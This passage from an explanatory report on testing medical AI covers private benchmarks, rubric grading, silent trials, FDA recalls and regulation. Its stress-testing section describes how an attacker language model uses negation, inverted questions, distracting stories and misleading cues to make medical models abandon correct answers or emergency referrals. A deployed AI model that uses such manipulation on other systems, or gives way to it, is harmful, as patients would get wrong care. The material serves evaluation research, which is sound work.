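These tests all lose value once a developer has trained on the cases. With a private test set, an independent body keeps the cases, runs each model on them and publishes only the score. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) now has one for chest X-rays, which Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) describe in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. RSNA has released 100 X-rays for anyone to use and keeps another 100 that only it may run models on.

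Wei and colleagues used 13,735 previously unreleased X-rays. One language model extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports, and another matched them to 12 labels, such as a lung nodule or an enlarged heart. The team then sampled 1,000 of the X-rays and had three chest radiologists from a group of 17 check the labels on each one without seeing the report. On 619 of them, most of the radiologists' votes disagreed at least partly with the software's labels. Many older datasets may have the same problem, because their labels also come from software that processed the reports, and nobody looked at the images again.

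The team chose the final 200 X-rays from 381 whose labels at least two radiologists had fully accepted, giving priority to rare findings and to X-rays with several findings. A model's score on this set will therefore differ from its accuracy on ordinary patients, though it's hard to know in which direction, since the selection favoured complicated X-rays but excluded disputed ones. Every X-ray has at least one finding, so the set can't be used to measure how often a model raises a false alarm about a healthy person.

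A hundred cases also give only a rough score. A model that gets 80 right has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, appears in fewer than ten cases, so even a model that finds every one could have a true failure rate of more than 25%.

Repeated attempts can make a private test set less reliable too. If a company submitted 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent mistakes, the best would score about 87% by luck. The organization that holds the cases can prevent this by limiting attempts and periodically replacing the cases.

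### Automated stress testing

Software can also keep a test's questions new by rewriting them while the test is running. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built a system in which one language model tries to make another fail. Nature Health published the study in July 2026, according to *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the Munich Center for Machine Learning.

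The attacking model starts from a MedQA question that the tested model has answered correctly, and has up to five rounds to get a wrong answer. The attacker can use only six tools: negating an answer, inverting the question (asking, for instance, which treatment is *not* suitable), or adding wrong options, a distracting story, a misleading cue or something physiologically impossible. MCML gives the example of a patient with a rash who anxiously mentions that his father recently had a heart attack.

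The 16 models had a median score of 86% on the original questions. The attacker then tried to overturn 100 correct answers from each model and succeeded on a median of 94%. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most resistant, but the attacker still overturned 69% of its sampled answers.

The 94% is the share of questions on which the attacker succeeded at least once in five rounds, choosing each new attack after reading the model's previous answer. If every round had an independent 43% chance of success, five rounds would succeed 1 − 0.57⁵ = 94% of the time. Most models failed within three rounds, which would correspond to about 61% per round. Even that is a high failure rate, but a doctor whose conversation with a model included one distracting detail would see fewer failures than the 94% suggests.

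Some of the altered questions are also harder than the originals. Inverting the question was the most effective alteration, succeeding 60% of the time on average, but people also misread questions containing "not". Pan and colleagues report no scores from doctors or students on the altered questions, so we don't know how much of the 94% is specific to language models.

The same study also tested a milder change that is easier to interpret, telling the models that more than one option could be correct. The median score fell only from 86% to 80%, and four models stayed above 90%, but three others (Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3) fell by more than 35%. Part of that drop may come from models choosing two options, which the new instruction allowed.

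The attacks also worked on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with marking criteria from 262 physicians. The attacker picked a criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make the model give an answer that violated it. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average.

In another part of the study, the attacker changed details that shouldn't affect medical advice. Adding a sentence that appealed to authority or to a recent case changed the recommendation in 81% of scenarios. Changes to the patient's social background, language or emotional tone each had this effect in about 24%. The attacker picked the version it predicted would do the most damage, so these figures are not rates for typical patients.

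The study's hallucination result has the same problem, more severely. The researchers used 131 prompts that had all produced false statements from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they report that an average of 74% did so in the newer models. They also report averages of 62.6% for commercial models and 72.5% for open ones, so the overall average can't be 74% unless they calculated it differently.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may resist these attacks better, either because they are sounder or because their developers trained them against the six tools, which Pan and colleagues warn could happen.

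### Examinations of clinical skill

Medical schools supplement written exams with objective structured clinical examinations, in which a student interviews an actor playing a patient, chooses what to examine, explains the findings to the actor and writes up the possible diagnoses. In *MedQA-CS*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 44 practice cases for the American version of this exam into a test for language models, with GPT-4 as the examiner.

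Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 62.35 out of 100, just ahead of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. The table shows two models' scores and the correlation between GPT-4's marks and those of medical experts, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Part of the examination | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Correlation between GPT-4's and experts' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the history | 72.0 | 62.1 | 0.90 |
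| Choosing the physical examination | 49.0 | 52.1 | 0.92 |
| Explaining and answering the patient | 77.6 | 78.5 | 0.47 |
| Listing possible diagnoses | 50.8 | 55.1 | 0.78 |

Both models scored highest on the part where GPT-4's marks were least reliable. The experts agreed well with one another on that part (0.86 or higher), so people can mark it consistently even if GPT-4 could not.

The history score is the share of a model's questions that match a prepared list and don't repeat earlier ones, so a sensible question that isn't on the list gets no credit. Yao and colleagues report no student scores on the 44 cases. They contrast the models' low scores with results above 90 on MedQA, but the two scales have little in common. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so 62.35 is weak evidence about current ones.

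The format is still useful because it shows where in a consultation a model goes wrong. It also revealed a weakness that written exams miss. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 21.2 for taking a history, while OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model of the same size, scored 10.6. Yao and colleagues suggest that training on medical knowledge made models like OpenBioLLM worse at following complicated instructions.

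They defend the small number of cases by noting that the real examination used only 12 per student. That argument is weaker for a model. Twelve cases are enough to assess a student partly because examiners know how human skills go together. For example, someone who takes a good history of chest pain can usually take a good history of stomach pain. Nobody has shown that this is true of language models.

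### Errors that rubric grading overlooks

HealthBench, LiveMedBench and similar tests mark open answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this marking detects clinical errors. They took answers written by o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. In one example, the altered answer gives a hundredfold overdose, but the two scores are indistinguishable.

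In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer judged that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. Twelve people, including five doctors and four medical students, reviewed 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair.

On all three benchmarks in the study, the most common result was a tie between the correct and the altered answer. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a version of AUROC that compares only the two answers in each pair:

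paired AUROC = share of pairs where the original scores higher + half the share of ties

HealthBench did best, at 0.599, which means its rubrics scored the original answer higher than the one with the error only about 20 percentage points more often than the reverse. For example, the result would be 0.60 if the original won 30% of comparisons, the altered answer won 10%, and 60% were ties.

HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, which is chance. It averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, so most facts in an answer go unchecked. InclusionMed took its pass rates for medical accuracy from this benchmark, so they don't rule out dangerous mistakes in the unchecked parts of the same answers.

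Rubrics were best at catching errors their writers had anticipated, such as treating an emergency as harmless or recommending the wrong treatment. They were poor at catching wrong doses and cut-off values, although the reviewers agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. A response can meet a criterion like "recommends paracetamol" even if the dose is wrong, and nobody can list every wrong number in advance.

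Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each type of error. It caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those newer than the grading model's training data. The second checked each claim in an answer with an internet search. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, the software selected the inserted error for checking in 88.7% of cases and found 87.5% of those errors unsupported, so it caught about 78% overall.

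The search also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody had confirmed that o3's answers were free of errors. Until someone checks those answers, the method is better suited to choosing answers for a doctor to review than to producing a score.

### From the laboratory to the next hospital

The seven tests can miss a shortcut, much as a rubric can miss a wrong dose, because nobody thought to look for it. The testers found the imagined product's main weakness only because they had heard of chest drains. A product that relies on a cue nobody has described yet could pass every test in the table, so a doctor should also read through the failures and look for what they have in common, as the radiologist working with Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did.

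A high failure rate in these tests can also overstate how often a program will fail in practice. Suppose a program fails on 40% of difficult cases, which make up only 2% of patients, and on 3% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is (0.02 × 40%) + (0.98 × 3%), or about 3.7%. Both rates matter, because the difficult cases may include the patients who most need a correct answer. But a developer can't calculate the overall rate without knowing how common difficult cases are, and hand-picked sets such as ClinEdge don't provide that information.

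The reasoning about the 50 emergencies also applies to outside validation, with hospitals as the units. If a program passes at all n randomly chosen hospitals, the upper 95% bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for such small numbers.) The bound is 95% after one hospital, 63% after three and 26% after ten. Validation sites are rarely chosen at random and tend to be large teaching hospitals with good equipment. A hospital that wasn't among them therefore needs to test the program on its own patients before relying on it.

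## Trials inside hospitals and the evidence regulators ask for

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a program on its current patients but hides the output from the people treating them, so that the program's mistakes don't affect their care. Researchers later compare the program's predictions with what happened. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) adds that a hospital can use the trial to choose alert thresholds and check that the program works with its computer systems. A program that passes can move to supervised use with a few patients, then to a comparison with ordinary care, and finally to routine use with continued monitoring.

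### A kidney model that flagged every scan

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test at a children's hospital in Toronto. Some babies have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. The swelling may go away by itself or need surgery, so doctors repeat ultrasounds every few months for years and sometimes add a test with a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The team had trained an image classifier to predict from an ultrasound which babies would need surgery.

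In a silent trial from August to December 2020, doctors treated their patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the program's predictions. A second silent trial followed.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images converted | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
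| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 scans, mostly because of their file format. The training images were JPEGs, which lose some fine detail when saved, unlike the PNGs used in the trial. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to 0.84. The team had suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average instead of 61) and differed in which kidney was blocked. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

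The team found this fix by experimenting on the trial's own scans, so it needed new patients to confirm that the fix worked. In the second trial, the AUROC was slightly higher than in the original test, but the threshold still needed adjusting. The team had set it to catch about 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but it caught 99% and also flagged nearly half of the others. Only 75 of the 711 scans were of kidneys that needed surgery, so about one flag in five was correct.

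Kwong and colleagues also compared results by ultrasound machine, sex, side and postcode, because staff could take much longer to notice a fault that affects only one machine than a program that flags everyone. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group.

Hospitals have no standard design to follow for a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that this stage has received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical studies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. A hospital told that a product has "passed a silent trial" therefore still has to find out what the trial measured.

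### What changes when doctors see the output

Supervised use with a small number of patients can reveal whether doctors will understand a program's advice, ignore it or follow it too readily, which a silent trial can't. At Penda Health, early use showed that warnings came too late in the visit, a problem no stored record would have revealed. The Boston study of AMIE was another example of supervised use.

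Neither study design can show whether patients do better with the program than without it, because neither has a comparison group. A randomised trial provides one by choosing at random which patients, clinicians or clinics get the program. In a stepped comparison, all the hospitals start without the program and switch it on at different dates, in random order. This suits a program that changes how a whole ward works, since the same staff can't easily work both ways at once. The analysis has to separate the program's effect from the effects of anything else that changed over the same months, such as a flu season.

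Small benefits take very large trials to detect. A common approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the bad outcome in the two groups and d is the difference between their rates. This gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, a trial needs about 2,400 patients per group to detect a halving to 1%, but about 75,000 per group to detect a fall to 1.8%. Penda's randomised trial had about 4,700 per group. The trial also assigned the tool to officers, not individual patients, which raises the number needed because patients of the same officer have similar results.

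Patients, equipment and guidelines keep changing after a trial ends, so a hospital has to keep checking how well a program performs. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* explains that this is hard because the hospital may learn the true outcome late or never, and because a useful program can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of those cases. The records show sepsis in only 20 of the 100, so the positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%. A hospital that looked only at this figure might switch off a program that was helping staff prevent sepsis.

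Hospitals can also track measures that don't depend on the outcome, such as the mix of inputs or the share of patients flagged. Either check would have caught the change in file format in Toronto, but these checks would not catch a change in treatment guidelines.

### What a complete report has to contain

Researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting such studies. Under TRIPOD+AI, which covers studies that build or test a prediction model, authors should report where the data came from, who the patients were, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including in different groups of patients.

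DECIDE-AI covers studies of a system's early use in live care, where the users matter as much as the program. Authors should report who used the system, how they learned to use it, whether they followed its advice, what went wrong, and any changes to the system during the study.

CONSORT-AI extends the standard checklist for randomised trials. It requires researchers to report the program's version, the skills its users need, how its output fed into decisions, and an analysis of its errors. They also have to explain how they chose the inputs and handled unusable ones. That would have mattered for the Thai eye clinics, because the laboratory study had used only readable photographs.

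None of these checklists sets a minimum level of performance. A paper can answer every item and still report that the program performs no better than chance, as Kwong and colleagues did for their first silent trial. Their openness let other hospitals learn from the fault, but the program still had to be fixed. A badly reported program may work well, but a hospital has no way to tell.

### How few studies use real patient data

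Most published research stops well before any of these stages. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises *The State of Clinical AI*, a January 2026 report by a network of Stanford and Harvard researchers. The report cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies tested models on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. Very few measured whether a model recognised its own uncertainty.

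The 5% is the share of studies that used patient data, so the share conducted in live care must be smaller if the review counted stored records as patient data. The review dates from 2025 and misses newer tests on hospital records, such as those by Schwethelm, Bao and their colleagues.

The report also describes benefits in practice. German radiologists who could choose to consult an AI system found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms. But in several other studies, clinicians followed wrong AI advice even when they could have detected the error, and did worse than they would have without AI.

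### Recalls soon after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices can be sold in the United States, and it lists more than 1,300 authorised devices that use AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices to the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

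The study found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for all devices that reached the market by the same route. This percentage measures how early the recalls came, not how likely an AI device is to be recalled. It is also inflated because many AI devices are so new that any recall so far has to be an early one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up was short for devices cleared after 2022.

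They also checked whether the public FDA summary for each device reported any clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, they found that devices whose summaries reported none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (margin of error 1.6 to 4.7). That is a good reason to look harder at such devices, but it doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways.

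The evidence that validation should be prospective is weaker. Recalled devices averaged 1.9 recalls each if they were tested on past data, 2.0 if they were tested prospectively, and 3.4 if they had no reported validation.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to report them. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's figures.

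### Injury reports and what they can prove

Doctors, patients and manufacturers can also report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list. Only about 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern problems unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable or a medical complication.

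The most serious reports involve TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In about its first three years, the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. In the roughly four years after the maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured. Two patients allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed to their strokes. TruDi's owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

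The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, from under three to about 25. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation didn't change. Publicity can also increase reporting, and the agency sometimes receives several reports about one event. To establish that the AI caused an injury, investigators would need to know which software version was running, where the screen showed the instrument, where it actually was, and whether the surgeon relied on the display.

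Even when a device clearly made an error, its AI may not have caused it. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all of them and concluded that its device had missed an event in one case. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these findings.

The reports can also understate harm. If a program and the radiologist both miss a small collapsed lung, the malfunction will probably go unreported because nobody knows it happened.

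### What the FDA asks for

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may not have used AI, according to an expert on device regulation quoted by Tuoi Tre News. Lee and colleagues note that the 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on people. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on the data and documents that makers of AI devices should supply.

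A maker that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again, unless the FDA has approved a plan for the change in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and their risks. The maker can then supply hospitals with a model retrained within the plan without a new application.

Some medical software needs no clearance because the law doesn't count it as a device. FDA slides list five such kinds, including electronic patient records, administrative software and tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle. The fifth, decision support for clinicians, is the most relevant to language models. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains where it draws the line. The full text, which a consultancy has transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists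 four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and doesn't replace their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

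A program that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device. So is one that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours, because a doctor has too little time to review the reasons. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes can fall outside the rules if it meets all four conditions. Since January 2026, the FDA has also chosen not to enforce its requirements when such a tool gives a single recommendation and only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version argued that it went beyond the law and held back innovation.

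The last condition assumes that a doctor who can see a program's reasons can judge them. In the study by Song and colleagues, better reasons made readers more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The FDA recognises that people rely too much on automated advice, especially under time pressure. It recommends that makers describe their data and validation results and point out missing inputs. These disclosures should help, but a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

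Software that gives medical recommendations to patients meets the definition of a medical device, although the FDA does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. The definition depends on what the maker intends the software to be used for, so the rules probably don't cover a general chatbot if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people use it for those purposes.

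According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. The decision-support guidance reissued on 29 January still refers readers to the withdrawn document, so developers may struggle to tell what clinical evidence the agency now expects.

### The European delay

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Makers of these devices will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, and provide for human oversight. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the date these requirements start for AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that the new date applies to medical devices and laboratory tests, which previously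 had a date of 2 August 2027.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. Medical devices must still meet the EU's existing device rules during the delay. The law also lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection.

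The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted manufacturers to meet the new requirements through device law alone. Its objection to parallel rules is reasonable where both sets require the same evidence in different paperwork, since doctors learn nothing new about the product from a second file.

### Stricter evidence and the cost of waiting

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective evaluation before clearance or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. In a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said that if such tools are going to spread, "we've got to test them on real people". The FDA may also have less capacity to find faults itself. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and former employees said the workload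 of some reviewers had nearly doubled.

The case against delay is that patients miss out on programs that work. Swedish radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support, and women elsewhere can't benefit from such a program until their own health system allows it. Handler describes a hospital study in which a model using wearable sensors predicted patients' deterioration 8 to 24 hours earlier than the standard alerts. Long trials are also a problem for language models because developers replace them every few months. By the time a two-year trial ends, hospitals may no longer be able to buy the version it tested.

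An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a program prevents 50 deaths a year if it works and causes 30 a year if it doesn't, and hospitals will use it for ten years unless a trial shows that it is harmful. A two-year trial settles the question, but nobody else can use the program until it ends. If p is the probability that the program works, then

lives saved by immediate release = 10 × (50p − 30(1 − p))

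lives saved by testing first = 8 × 50p

Testing first saves more lives than immediate release when p is below 75%, and fewer when p is above that. If the test took only five months and were equally informative, testing first would be the better choice up to a p of about 93%.

A silent trial is less informative than a randomised trial because it can't measure how doctors will respond, but the first one in Toronto took only five months and exposed a fault that made the program useless. Delay is therefore a weak reason not to require a silent trial, though it is a stronger reason not to require a randomised trial for every update. Clearances that expire would let patients use a promising program while its maker collects evidence. The first patients to use it would still bear the risk, so this approach makes most sense when mistakes are easy to notice and correct.
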